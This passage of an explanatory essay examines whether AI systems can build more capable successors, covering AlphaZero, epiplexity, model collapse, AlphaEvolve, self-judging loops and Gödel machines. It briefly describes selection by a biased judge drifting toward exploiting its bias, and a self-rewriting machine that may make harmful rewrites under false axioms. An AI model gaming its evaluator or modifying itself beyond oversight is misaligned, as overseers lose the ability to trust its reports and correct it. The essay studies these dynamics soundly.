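A more intelligent program need not be more complex, even among simple predictors. A commenter on *Contra Anton* imagines two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred measured points and joins them with straight lines. The second stores the ball's starting position and velocity and the strength of the Moon's gravity, and calculates the parabola. The second program is shorter and predicts better. A system that replaced the first with the second would have built a more capable successor without any new measurements.

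The post gives a more general reason. Describing exactly which mistakes a poor reasoner makes, and in which situations, can take any number of bits, while an ideal reasoner has no mistakes to describe.

A defender of the argument can reply that we should compare the *shortest* programs at each level of accuracy. If p1 is the shortest program that reaches a given accuracy, then any program that predicts better must be at least as long. That is true, but it constrains only a system that is already the shortest possible for its accuracy. We have no reason to think the first AI system able to do AI research will be that short, since people will have built it by training very large networks on very messy data. Another commenter points to a theorem that a program able to learn *every* sequence up to a high level of complexity must itself be highly complex. This does limit small programs, but predicting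 the real world requires learning far fewer sequences than that.

Kolmogorov complexity also takes no account of time or quantity. McCabe guesses that a billion personal computers are within a few orders of magnitude of the complexity of one, but points out that the same is not true of their usefulness. If the machines are identical, a billion are only slightly more complex than one, because a description of one plus an instruction to make a billion of them describes them all.

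Yampolskiy sketches a related proof that does not rely on complexity. He argues that if a program can produce a modified version that solves some problem, the original could already solve it, since making the modification can count as part of the solution. It would follow that no program could build a more capable one. *Complexity and Intelligence* dismisses this kind of reasoning as the view that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist". The proof works only if "can solve" means eventually bringing about a solution, given unlimited time and the help of any machines the program builds along the way. If capability instead means what a system can do with stated resources, a program may be able to build a more capable one, which solves in a minute a problem its maker could not have solved in a century.

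### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, is the clearest case of capability growing without new information from outside. It learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules alone, without studying human games.

AlphaZero began with a neural network with random weights. Given a position, the network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search procedure looked ahead, using the network's suggestions to decide which lines to explore, and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. The program played games against itself this way, then trained the network to predict the moves the search had found and the results of the games. The improved network made the search stronger, which produced better games for further training.

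*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that AlphaZero's game rules and learning algorithm are simple to describe, while its trained network stores megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. Yet classical information theory seems to imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. The rules, the learning program, the starting random numbers and the length of the training run determine every weight, so the Kolmogorov complexity of the finished network is hardly more than that of the untrained system. A copy that stops training after one game and a copy that stops after ten million have almost the same shortest description, although the first plays at random and the second would beat any human.

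The bound is correct, because the merits of every chess move follow from the rules. But a player cannot work out the best move from the rules in three minutes. AlphaZero turned the rules, a short description that is nearly useless during a game, into a long list of numbers that a computer can use immediately. AlphaZero is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a system needs new outside data to produce a much more capable successor.

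AlphaZero relied on an outside check, so it does not show that a system can improve without one. As Zenil and colleagues argue, the rules and the winning condition stay fixed, so a bad plan loses even if the current network rates it highly. This check needed no contact with the outside world because the programmers had put the rules inside the computer at the start. Chess is unusual in having a complete test of success that takes little computation. In 2008, Mahoney imagined a similar scheme in which modified copies of an agent play chess and the loser dies. He noticed that no further improvement is possible once the players have solved the game.

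### Proofs that are already in the axioms

Mathematics has no comparable final game, but proofs relate to axioms much as good chess moves relate to rules. A short program could list every possible text in order of length, run each through a proof checker, print the first valid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and then stop. It would eventually find one, because Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s. The printed proof would have very low Kolmogorov complexity, at most that of the axioms, the checker, the statement of the theorem and a few lines of code. By this measure, the proof contains almost nothing that Fermat did not have when he wrote the statement down in the 1630s, yet finding one took mathematicians more than 350 years.

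The difference lies in the amount of computation. If the shortest formal proof were a million bits long, the program might have to check about 10^301,030 texts to find it. A mathematician who finds the proof by insight does something the program could never do in practice, but adds no information in either the classical or the algorithmic sense.

*Complexity and Intelligence* goes further and argues that, for mathematics, observing the world hardly helps. Given unlimited memory, a closed system could list every experience it might have within some number of steps, and its reaction to each. The list would include any proof it might have come across in the world. This is correct in principle but of no use to a system with a real computer, which might learn a great deal from a mathematics library because reading a proof takes far less computation than finding one. No system can prove everything,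 since some true statements do not follow from a given set of axioms, but that limit applies to human mathematicians too.

### Information that costs something to extract

Zenil and colleagues give an example that distinguishes the information in data from the information a system can extract from it. One box in a row of 1,024 contains a mark, and all positions are equally likely. Finding the mark takes 10 bits, because 2^10 is 1,024. The row contains all 10 bits because it fully determines the answer, but the searcher has time to open only 512 boxes.

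Half the time the searcher finds the mark and gains all 10 bits. The other half of the time the mark must be in one of the 512 unopened boxes. Locating it among those would take 9 more bits, so the searcher has gained only one. The average is half of 10 plus half of 1, or 5.5 bits. In general, with n boxes and b inspections, the average gain is

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b)

With 256 inspections it is about 2.8 bits. With 1,023 it is the full 10, because a mark not found by then must be in the last box. The contents of the boxes are the same in every case.

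From examples like this, Zenil and colleagues define accessible information as the most that any procedure within a given budget could extract from fixed evidence. A bigger budget can raise it, but never above the total information in the evidence. Although they doubt that today's language models can improve themselves without extra machinery for building and testing explicit hypotheses, they accept that information conservation cannot settle the question, because it holds for both good methods and useless ones.

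Working out what data implies is often harder than the example of opening boxes one at a time suggests. An eavesdropper's data may fully determine the content of an encrypted message, because only one key decrypts it into sensible English. Finding a 256-bit key by trying every possibility could take about 10^77 attempts. Nobody knows a much faster way to break a well-designed cipher, so a more intelligent successor may do no better than its maker. The computation needed to work out what data implies varies from case to case, and information theory does not measure it.

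### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues have proposed a measure called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". They intend it to capture how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, leaving out the noise.

To define it, they consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T. A program that predicts well allows a short encoding of the data, since likely outcomes need few bits. But a more elaborate program takes more bits to write down. For each program P, they add the two costs:

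length of P + average number of bits needed to encode the data using P

The best program, P*, minimizes this total. The epiplexity of the data is the length of P*. The rest of the total, the bits that P* cannot predict, is the time-bounded entropy. A string of coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program assigns equal chances to heads and tails. The string 010101… is low in both. English text has a substantial amount of both, because a program needs a lot of grammar and knowledge to predict it and will still often be wrong.

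How much information a string contains depends on how much computing time the observer has. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from true noise. The output has little information by Kolmogorov's measure, because the generator and the seed are enough to reproduce it. But Finzi and colleagues prove that the output's time-bounded entropy is nearly maximal for a fast observer without the seed. Deterministic computation can therefore create information in this sense, though here it creates only noise.

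Nobody can search through all possible programs, so the researchers train neural networks and estimate how much information each absorbs. The simpler method uses the loss curve, which records how badly the network predicts each new piece of data during training. They subtract the final loss from the loss at each point and add up the differences. If the losses on three successive pieces are 5, 4 and 3 bits, and the final network's loss would be 3 bits on each, the network has absorbed about 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 bits. The estimate is zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for trivial data, because the loss falls at once. A more rigorous method trains a second network on examples generated by the first and counts the bits needed to guide its training. This is typically 2 to 10 times slower. The simpler method usually gives estimates several times larger, but the two methods rank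 data fairly similarly by how much structure they have.

One of their experiments shows how much difference the computation makes. They used rows of 64 cells, each on or off, where a cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. There are 256 rules of this kind, so 8 bits identify any of them. The researchers applied a rule 48 times to random starting rows and trained language models to predict the final row from the first, using 100 million tokens of data (the small chunks of text that language models process). They compared three rules:

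| Rule | What happened in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model soon predicted almost perfectly | Low | Low |
| 30 | The model made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | The model kept improving slowly | Medium | High |

All three programs are equally short and take the same time to run. Only rule 54 produced data that a model could keep learning from, because its patterns are complicated but partly predictable. So when a system generates its own training data, what it computes matters more than how much computing it does.

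Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee usefulness, because it counts structure of every kind, whether or not it helps with a particular task. They trained some models on the moves of chess games followed by the final position, and others on the final position followed by the moves. The second order had higher epiplexity, since the model had to work out how the game might have reached that position. After further training, the models trained on the second order were clearly better than the others at judging which side had the better position, but did only about as well on chess puzzles.

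A weaker model can sometimes learn more structure than a stronger one. In another experiment with rule 54, models without enough computing power to follow the rule step by step learned an increasingly elaborate set of shortcuts. Above a certain amount of computing power, a model that worked through the steps predicted better, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply because this model had learned the short rule and no longer needed the shortcuts. The researchers have also proved less than the experiments might suggest. They show, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that some data have epiplexity that grows with the logarithm of their size. They describe this growth as very modest and far below that in natural data.

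### The no-free-lunch theorem

Yampolskiy cites a further obstacle, the no-free-lunch theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s. The theorems cover search methods that try candidate designs one at a time, never repeat one, and receive a score for each. Averaged over *all possible* ways of assigning scores to designs, with each assignment equally likely, all such methods perform equally well, so a superintelligent designer would do no better on average than one that picked at random.

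The result depends on assuming that every assignment of quality to designs is equally likely. Suppose there are 1,000 designs, each either good or bad. There are 2^1000 possible assignments, and treating them as equally likely is the same as deciding each design's quality by a separate coin toss. If you tested 999 of the designs, you would learn nothing about the last. By the counting argument that Finzi and colleagues review, fewer than one in 2^100 of these assignments has a description even 100 bits shorter than the full list. So the average is almost entirely over worlds in which quality is random noise.

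Real engineering problems are very different from this. A small change to a good network usually leaves it fairly good, and a method that works on a small model often works on a larger one. The theorem still implies that a designer needs some assumptions that suit the world it is in. An AI system trained on the scientific literature starts with many such assumptions, drawn from people's past observations.

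### What a builder of AI has to observe

Whether an AI system can work out how to build a better one or must observe the world to find out depends on the kind of improvement. A training run is a computation. If a laboratory already has the code, the data and the test questions, these determine the score a new network design would get, just as the rules of chess determine the value of an opening. Researchers call the run an experiment because they cannot predict the result, but it adds no information about the outside world. The data-processing inequality therefore does not stop a sealed system from discovering faster code, better network designs or more efficient ways to train.

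Information theory does forbid the system from learning facts that its data leave open, such as what customers will want next year or whether a particular batch of chips has a defect. This limit bears on the premise of autonomy, because a process that needs such facts must get them from outside. It bears on the premise of possibility only where the successor has to know something that its maker has no way to find out. The outside source need not be a person. Zenil and colleagues distinguish a system that works without people from one cut off from evidence, and note that an autonomous system could read instruments and run its own experiments. A sensor that sends a million bits a second can deliver more bits in a thousandth of a second than 10^30 steps of computing could add to the million-bit program, although many of those bits may be noise.

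Information theory sets no useful limit on what a system can work out from what it already knows. The obstacle is the amount of computation required, which bears on the premise of pace. In practice, what a system could deduce also overlaps with what it has to learn by experiment. Whether a new molecule is poisonous may follow from known physical laws, but calculating the answer could take far more resources than testing the molecule on cells in a dish. An AI system might then need a laboratory even though its data already implied the answer.

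## Copying, variation and selection: where improvement comes from

An AI system can write as much training material for a successor as its computing time allows, but volume alone does not make the successor better. If the successor learns only to reproduce what its predecessor writes, it can at best become a perfect copy. To surpass the predecessor, the process also needs outputs that differ from the usual ones and a way to select the good ones.

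### The best imitation is a copy

Training penalises a language model for giving low probability to the text it reads. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so an output that the model thought had a chance of 1/2 costs one bit, and one with a chance of 1/4 costs two. Now suppose that all the text comes from a predecessor whose outputs have probabilities Q, and that the successor's own probabilities are R. Zenil and colleagues write the average penalty as

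H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the entropy of the predecessor's output, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and does not depend on the successor. D(Q‖R) measures how far the successor's probabilities depart from the predecessor's. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so an exact copy receives the lowest possible penalty.

For example, suppose a question has two possible answers and the predecessor gives the right one 70 per cent of the time. A successor that does the same has an average penalty of 0.88 bits. A successor that is right 90 per cent of the time is more capable, but its penalty is 1.10 bits, because it gives too little probability to the wrong answers in its training data. Further training would push it back towards 70 per cent.

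This result applies only when the successor imitates everything its predecessor produces. A successor can instead imitate its predecessor's best work, as AlphaZero's network did when it learned to predict the moves that a slow search had found. A system could also answer each question a hundred times and train its successor on the most common answer. In the example, the most common answer would almost always be right, so the successor's accuracy on that question would rise from 70 per cent to nearly 100. But this method strengthens whatever tendency the predecessor already has, so on a question where the predecessor was right only 30 per cent of the time, the successor would almost always be wrong.

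### How copying loses variety

A successor sees only a finite sample of its predecessor's output. In the simplest model, each generation draws N samples from the one before and adopts the proportions in the sample as its own probabilities. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as

V = 1 − (q₁² + q₂² + …)

where q₁, q₂ and so on are the probabilities of the different outputs. V is the chance that two outputs drawn at random will differ.

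Two outputs drawn from the new generation come from the same item in the sample with probability 1/N, in which case they are identical. Otherwise, they come from two separate outputs of the old generation, which differ with probability V. The expected diversity of the new generation is therefore (1 − 1/N) × V.

With N = 100, each generation loses on average 1 per cent of the remaining diversity. About 37 per cent is left after 100 generations and under 1 per cent after 500. Eventually every output is the same, and which one survives is random. Population geneticists use the same equation to describe genetic drift.

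With a million samples per generation, 100 generations would reduce diversity by only about 0.01 per cent. But a fact that appears in one output in a million has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of a million, and once it is gone, copying cannot bring it back. Specialised knowledge can therefore disappear while overall diversity hardly changes. Zenil and colleagues stress that the calculation describes pure resampling and not neural networks in general, which also make their own errors.

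### Model collapse and its remedies

Model collapse is the decline of models that train on the output of earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known experiments on it in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained another on text the first had written, and so on. Rare content disappeared first and errors built up. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval churches produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was much smaller when the researchers kept a tenth of the original articles in the data.

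Those experiments threw away most or all of the old data at every step. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping all of it. They trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories. The error on real test stories rose from generation to generation when each model's stories replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell slightly when they were added to it. The larger dataset explained only part of the difference, because the error still rose, though more slowly, when the dataset grew just as fast but contained only the newest model's stories.

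For simple linear models, Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that keeping old data puts a limit on the error. The three ways of handling data differ in how much error each generation adds:

- If new data replace old data, every generation adds the same amount, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, and the error grows in proportion to the number of generations.
- If the dataset grows but contains only the newest model's output, the additions shrink as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on. This sum grows slowly but has no limit.
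- If all the data stay, the additions shrink as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never adds up to more than 1.65.

Keeping old data doesn't always work as well in practice. Models that generated pictures of faces still lost details such as glasses, only much more slowly. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes how a model trained on the accumulated mixture can also end up worse than one trained on the real data alone. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the sample size changes. Model collapse therefore results from particular ways of training and is not a limit on systems that generate their own data, although avoiding it does not by itself make them improve.

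### How small the outside share can be

Zenil and colleagues worked out how much outside data a loop needs to stay accurate. In their model, each generation is a mixture:

new model = α × outside data + (1 − α) × old model

Each round multiplies the remaining difference between the model and the outside data by 1 − α, where α is the outside share. The difference can approach zero even if α does too. Suppose α is 1/2 in the first generation, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The fraction of the original difference that remains is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, so after 99 generations a hundredth is left, and α has fallen to 1 per cent.

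If the share of outside data falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the fraction of the original error that remains is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 and so on. This product never drops below a half, so half of the error is never removed. The two schedules differ in the sum of their shares, which grows without limit in the first but never exceeds 0.65 in the second. Outside data can therefore remove the error even as its share shrinks towards zero, as long as the sum of the shares grows without limit.

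Sampling noise adds another requirement. In this model, it is enough for the *number* of outside examples per generation to grow without limit as well. A hundredth generation that trains on about 10,000 samples, with an outside share of 1 per cent, needs only about 100 outside examples.

This matters for the premise of autonomy because it shows that a loop can rely less and less on outside data without drifting from the truth. However, the model converges on the outside data and does not surpass it. If that data is human writing, the system will write as people do. To surpass the data, the loop needs a way to select some outputs over others.

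### Filtering the copies

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on only 500 real images to draw handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own drawings. Without a filter, the drawings degraded badly. When an outside verifier accepted or rejected each drawing, they became sharp and looked about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images.

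The verifier supplied the information that the 500 images lacked. It gave only a yes or no for each drawing, but thousands of these answers together contained much of the verifier's information. Yi and colleagues proved, in a simple statistical model, that repeated filtering eventually takes the system to the verifier's best estimate. A stricter verifier changes how quickly the system gets there, but not where it ends up.

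Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10 and the verifier is centred on 10.5. A system that starts with an estimate of 12 will improve until it reaches about 10.5. But a system that starts at 10.1 will also drift to 10.5 and get worse. Unless the verifier is unbiased, early gains level off and may reverse.

### Ashby's chess player

In a 1952 paper, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued that a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer if it varied its play at random, kept the variations that led to wins and dropped the others. The obvious objection is that everything in the machine comes from the designer, but the designer would not need to know which variations were good.

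The American engineers Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner objected that randomness adds no information, and Levin's theorem later confirmed that they were right. The machine does not need true randomness, because it could test a list of variations in a fixed order.

Ashby was nevertheless right that the machine could outplay its designer, because it learns from the results of its games. Each decision to keep or drop a variation can provide up to one bit of information about what wins, so 1,000 decisions can provide up to 1,000 bits that the designer never gave the machine. If the machine plays only against copies of itself, as AlphaZero did, the results follow from the rules of chess, but the designer could not have worked them out. In 1959, Arthur Samuel at IBM described a draughts program that learned to play better than he did, although it adjusted its settings by a more directed method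 than Ashby's.

Random variation is useful in practice because it can produce moves the designer would never have considered. But it has to be combined with a test that selects among those moves, since variation alone leads to the drift described above and a test has no effect when there is nothing new to select.

### Amplifying selection

Ashby generalised the idea in a 1956 essay on what he called an intelligence amplifier. He argued that solving a problem largely means selecting the right answer from many possibilities. A long enough random sequence contains every answer, so the hard part is recognising the right one. He proposed building machines that amplify a person's power to select, much as an engine amplifies its operator's strength.

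A person who compares designs by hand might choose the best of 1,000, which is about 10 bits of selection. If the person instead only writes down the criterion, and a machine uses it to choose the best of a billion designs, that is about 30 bits of selection.

Selection from noise soon becomes impractical, however, because each additional bit doubles the number of candidates. Blind guessing has no realistic chance of finding a particular 1,000-bit text. But if a machine can test after each change whether the text is closer to the target, it can settle one bit at a time and needs only about 1,000 tests. Ashby's amplifier therefore works best when the test detects partial progress, so that later variations can build on earlier successes.

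### Choosing with an imperfect judge

The gain from selection also depends on the accuracy of the judge. Suppose an AI system proposes 100 changes to its successor, and their true values follow a normal distribution. A perfect judge would pick the best change, which on average would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the candidate with the highest score will score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Its true quality will on average be only about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, because part of its high score comes from the judge's mistakes. A perfect judge would do as well by choosing from six candidates.

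| Candidates | Gain with a perfect judge | Gain with a judge whose correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 |

The table gives average gains in standard deviations. With the imperfect judge, raising the number of candidates from 100 to a million increases the gain to slightly less than a perfect judge achieves with 100. AI makes candidates easy to generate, so in this example it is better to improve the judge than to generate more candidates.

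The judge's scores would also overstate progress. At a correlation of 0.5, errors account for three quarters of the variation in the scores, and so for three quarters of the winner's apparent lead. The system still makes real progress if the errors differ in every round, though more slowly than the scores indicate. But if the judge always makes the same mistake, such as preferring long answers, repeated selection will favour longer and longer answers until the length does harm.

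Selection can continue for many rounds. If the system makes 100 new variations of each winner, with the same spread as before, ten rounds with the imperfect judge would yield a total gain of about 12.5 standard deviations. Each round adds the same amount in this calculation. In practice, whether the gains shrink depends on the system's ability to keep finding useful variations and the judge's ability to tell them apart.

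### AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that combines variation and selection on an industrial scale. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes an evaluation function that gives any version a score. The system then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks a program from its database, along with some other earlier programs and their scores.
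2. Language models read these and propose changes to the code.
3. The evaluation function runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The new program goes into the database, where it may serve as a starting point later.

Variation in AlphaEvolve is far from random, because its language models encode a great deal of programming knowledge. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals for a problem, whereas FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system that used smaller models with less context, needed millions. AlphaEvolve's database also keeps a variety of programs, which protects against the loss of diversity that comes from copying only the current best.

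Tests showed that the cycle of accumulated selection and better variation both mattered. When the language models started from the same program every time instead of building on earlier successes, the results were clearly worse on both test problems. Using only a small language model also made the results worse on the one problem where it was tested.

AlphaEvolve has improved the training of Google's Gemini models, which supply its proposals. It worked on a kernel, a small program that repeats a basic calculation many times, in this case the multiplication of large tables of numbers. The system searched for better ways to divide the calculation into pieces, with the running time on real chips as the outside check. The researchers tested the best version on half of the table sizes, which they had kept out of the search. The kernel became 23 per cent faster on average, which cut Gemini's total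 training time by 1 per cent. The search took days instead of the months engineers had needed.

These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5 per cent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Further gains have to come from other parts of the process. AlphaEvolve found some of these. Its new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7 per cent of the computing power in Google's data centres, and it sped up another kernel, used by many AI models, by 32 per cent. It also simplified a circuit for a future chip, though the ordinary design software found the same simplification independently.

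Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said that the feedback from one version of AlphaEvolve to the next took months. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure, regularly used to design its next generation of AI chips. In two days, the system found better rules for managing a computer's short-term memory, work that had previously taken people months.

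AlphaEvolve supports the premise that AI systems can build more capable successors, since it made the training of its own successors measurably more efficient. It is weaker evidence that they can do so autonomously, because people chose the problems and wrote the evaluation functions. The method also works only where a program can do the scoring, and the promise of a new line of research is harder to score than a kernel's running time.

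### When a model judges better than it writes

If no evaluation function exists, a model might act as its own judge. This can help only if the model is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Researchers call the difference the generation-verification gap. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds:

- A computational gap exists when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but recovering them from their product may take far longer.
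- A factual gap is like the difference between recalling a name and recognising it in a list.
- An aesthetic gap lets a reader recognise great prose without being able to write any. Language models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own and still be unable to match it.

Davidson and colleagues taught eight language models invented facts, such as the name of a drug that cures an imaginary disease, to study the gap between recognising a fact and producing it. All the models learned to recognise a fact as true before they could produce it when asked. With enough training, the gap usually closed. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the old ones collapsed, while the ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

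A model that recognises more facts than it can recall could improve itself by guessing many answers and training on those it recognises as correct. But the gain would stop once it could recall everything it recognises, and it would never learn a fact missing from its training data. The model can also misjudge answers. When Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to one of the invented facts and retrained the models, the models gave the new answer when asked, but still accepted the old one as correct too.

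A computational gap is more useful for recursive self-improvement because it remains after the model has recalled all it knows. There are always harder problems with checkable answers. However, the model must be able to check those answers reliably, or have a program that does.

### Where self-training levels off

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, offer a simple mathematical account of what happens when a model trains on the answers it judges best. They track two quantities: the model's uncertainty about a typical answer, and its lower uncertainty about the answer it selects from several attempts. Both fall during training, at rates that depend on the gap between them. In its simplest form, the model is

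- rate of fall for typical answers = α × gap
- rate of fall for selected answers = β × gap

Suppose the uncertainties in answering and judging start at 1.0 and 0.6, and α is 1. If β is 0.2, so that judging improves a fifth as fast as answering, they meet at 0.5. If β is 0.5, they meet at 0.2. In both cases the gap shrinks exponentially, and progress stops when it closes. Their experiments on several language models produced curves of roughly this shape.

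The levelling off comes from the assumption that α is greater than β. Sun and colleagues assume this to describe how models behave, and do not derive it from how neural networks work. If judging improved as fast as answering, the gap would never close, and their equations would predict the steady progress that recursive self-improvement needs. The equations also measure uncertainty rather than correctness, so a model could follow the predicted curve by becoming more confident in its mistakes.

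*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measured correctness directly, using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, if Ann says "Bob and I are both knaves", she can't be a knight, because her statement would then be true and make her a knave. So Ann is a knave, her statement is false, and Bob must be a knight. Puzzles with more people are harder, but each has exactly one correct answer.

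The researchers gave a model puzzles without answers. It produced several solutions to each, judged every solution repeatedly, and kept those on which its verdicts mostly agreed. It then trained to prefer the solutions it had accepted to those it had rejected. Except for the puzzles themselves, this was a closed loop. For comparison, the researchers also trained the model with the true answers as the judge. A version of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters achieved these results:

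| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One round with the model as judge | 40.7% |
| Two rounds with the model as judge | 43.3% |
| Three rounds with the model as judge | 44.1% |
| One round with the model as judge, then one with the true answers | 53.2% |

The gains from successive rounds were 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 percentage points. These are the best results from several settings, and in some of the others the third round made the model worse. Starting with easy puzzles and moving on to harder ones raised the final figure only to 44.8 per cent. But a single round with the true answers added 12.5 points to a model that had already trained on its own judgements. The model could still learn, so its own judgements were limiting its progress.

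The quality of those judgements depended strongly on model size. The smallest version, with 1 billion parameters, improved only from 7.8 to 8.4 per cent. A version with 12 billion parameters, which revised its solutions using its own feedback, reached 52.8 per cent, almost the same as the 53.6 per cent it achieved with the true answers. So the level at which self-training stalls is not fixed, and a better model may not need an answer key on problems like these. But Qi and colleagues found only modest gains, and sometimes losses, on more realistic reasoning tasks.

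Their experiments used small models and a simple form of self-training, so the plateau they observed doesn't prove that further improvement is impossible. However, a survey by Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern across a wider range of evidence. It ranks checks from formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, down to a model's unaided self-evaluation, and finds that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger with higher-ranked checks. In one study it cites, language models revised drafts of literary translations. The revisions made the drafts more fluent and closer to the models' usual style, but did less to correct the meaning. Most newer systems in the survey therefore rely on some outside signal, such as the result of running code or information from a source.

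Zitong Yang, who completed a doctorate on self-improving AI at Stanford in 2026, draws a similar conclusion about AI research. "The real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification," he told Martin Schlak for *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (2026). Yang warned that a system unable to tell whether its work is good might stall after the first loop. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model did improve after its first round, but about three quarters of its gain over three rounds came in that round.

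## Checking that a successor is better: proof and testing

A builder can try to prove that its successor is better, or test it, rather than rely on its own opinion. If its assumptions are true, a proof can cover every situation the successor will meet and every successor it goes on to build, while a test covers only the cases somebody tried. The best-known theoretical design for a self-improving machine relies on proof, but the systems researchers have built rely on tests.

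### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the cost of each operation, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the machine's own starting code. They also define a utility function, usually the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life. It then works as follows:

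1. While the problem solver deals with the environment, the proof searcher runs small programs that write proofs. They can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of logic or recording what the machine's memory contains, so no invalid step can get in.
2. These programs can also propose a rewrite, which is code that may replace any part of the software.
3. The searcher checks whether a proof has reached a "target theorem". This states that making the rewrite at a particular moment gives higher expected utility than carrying on without it.
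4. If the proof is complete and the moment has not passed, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace even the proof searcher.

"Better" means better according to the utility function, which need not mean more capable. Schmidhuber describes an environment that gives the most reward for repeating one simple action forever. The machine may then delete its proof searcher, since searching wastes time.

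### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber proved that if the utility function can be written formally and the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal". He means that making the rewrite has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find another.

The theorem holds because "carrying on without it" includes every rewrite that the searcher might find later. Suppose the present software, if never rewritten, has an expected reward of 100. Rewrite A would raise this to 110 but delete the proof searcher, which would otherwise soon have found rewrite B, with an expected reward of 150. Carrying on without A therefore has an expected reward of 150, so the target theorem for A is false and the machine keeps searching. For the same reason, a proof in favour of a rewrite takes into account all the later rewrites it makes possible.

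A rewrite is guaranteed to be optimal only relative to what this particular searcher would have found. The guarantee applies only to rewrites the machine makes, and it may make none. Consistent axioms are not enough to ensure that the guarantee holds, because they can still be false. For example, if they understate how long some operation takes, the machine might prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

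Yampolskiy describes another difficulty, the "procrastination paradox". If a change is worth as much tomorrow as today, the machine has no reason to make it today, and tomorrow it will be in the same position. Schmidhuber's alternative target theorem requires only that the rewrite be at least as good as carrying on without it. This lets the machine make the change today, but it also allows rewrites that achieve nothing.

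### Why nobody runs one

The proof searcher that Schmidhuber specifies divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs and gives longer programs much smaller shares. If the programming language has 32 instructions and the shortest program that works is 20 instructions long, that program gets one part in 32^20, or about 10^30, of the time. Even if the program needs only a thousandth of a second to write the proof, the search could take more than a billion times the age of the universe. The machine can replace its searcher with a faster one, but it has to use the slow one to find the proof that justifies the replacement. Designers could start with a better searcher, since the optimality theorem holds for any searcher.

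Better proof search wouldn't help if there is no proof to find. Suppose a coding agent, a language model with tools for editing and running software, is considering whether to add a code search tool. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the effect depends on the model's training and on the task, and that a tool that helps in one setup may confuse the agent in another. The only axioms anyone has for how a large neural network will react to a new tool are the network's weights. With billions of weights, the obvious way to get an answer is to run the network, which is a test rather than a proof.

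AI researchers constantly adopt changes because they did well in experiments, without proof that they are improvements. This counts against Schmidhuber's reason for not worrying about improvements that lack a proof, which was that in such cases "humans cannot do much either". A Gödel machine could in principle also rely on experiments, since its axioms can include probabilities and it might prove that an experiment is worth running. But someone would have to supply axioms that connect the experiment's result to future rewards.

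### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no program can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Yampolskiy argues from this that a system searching arbitrary programs for a better version of itself has no general test for whether a candidate is intelligent.

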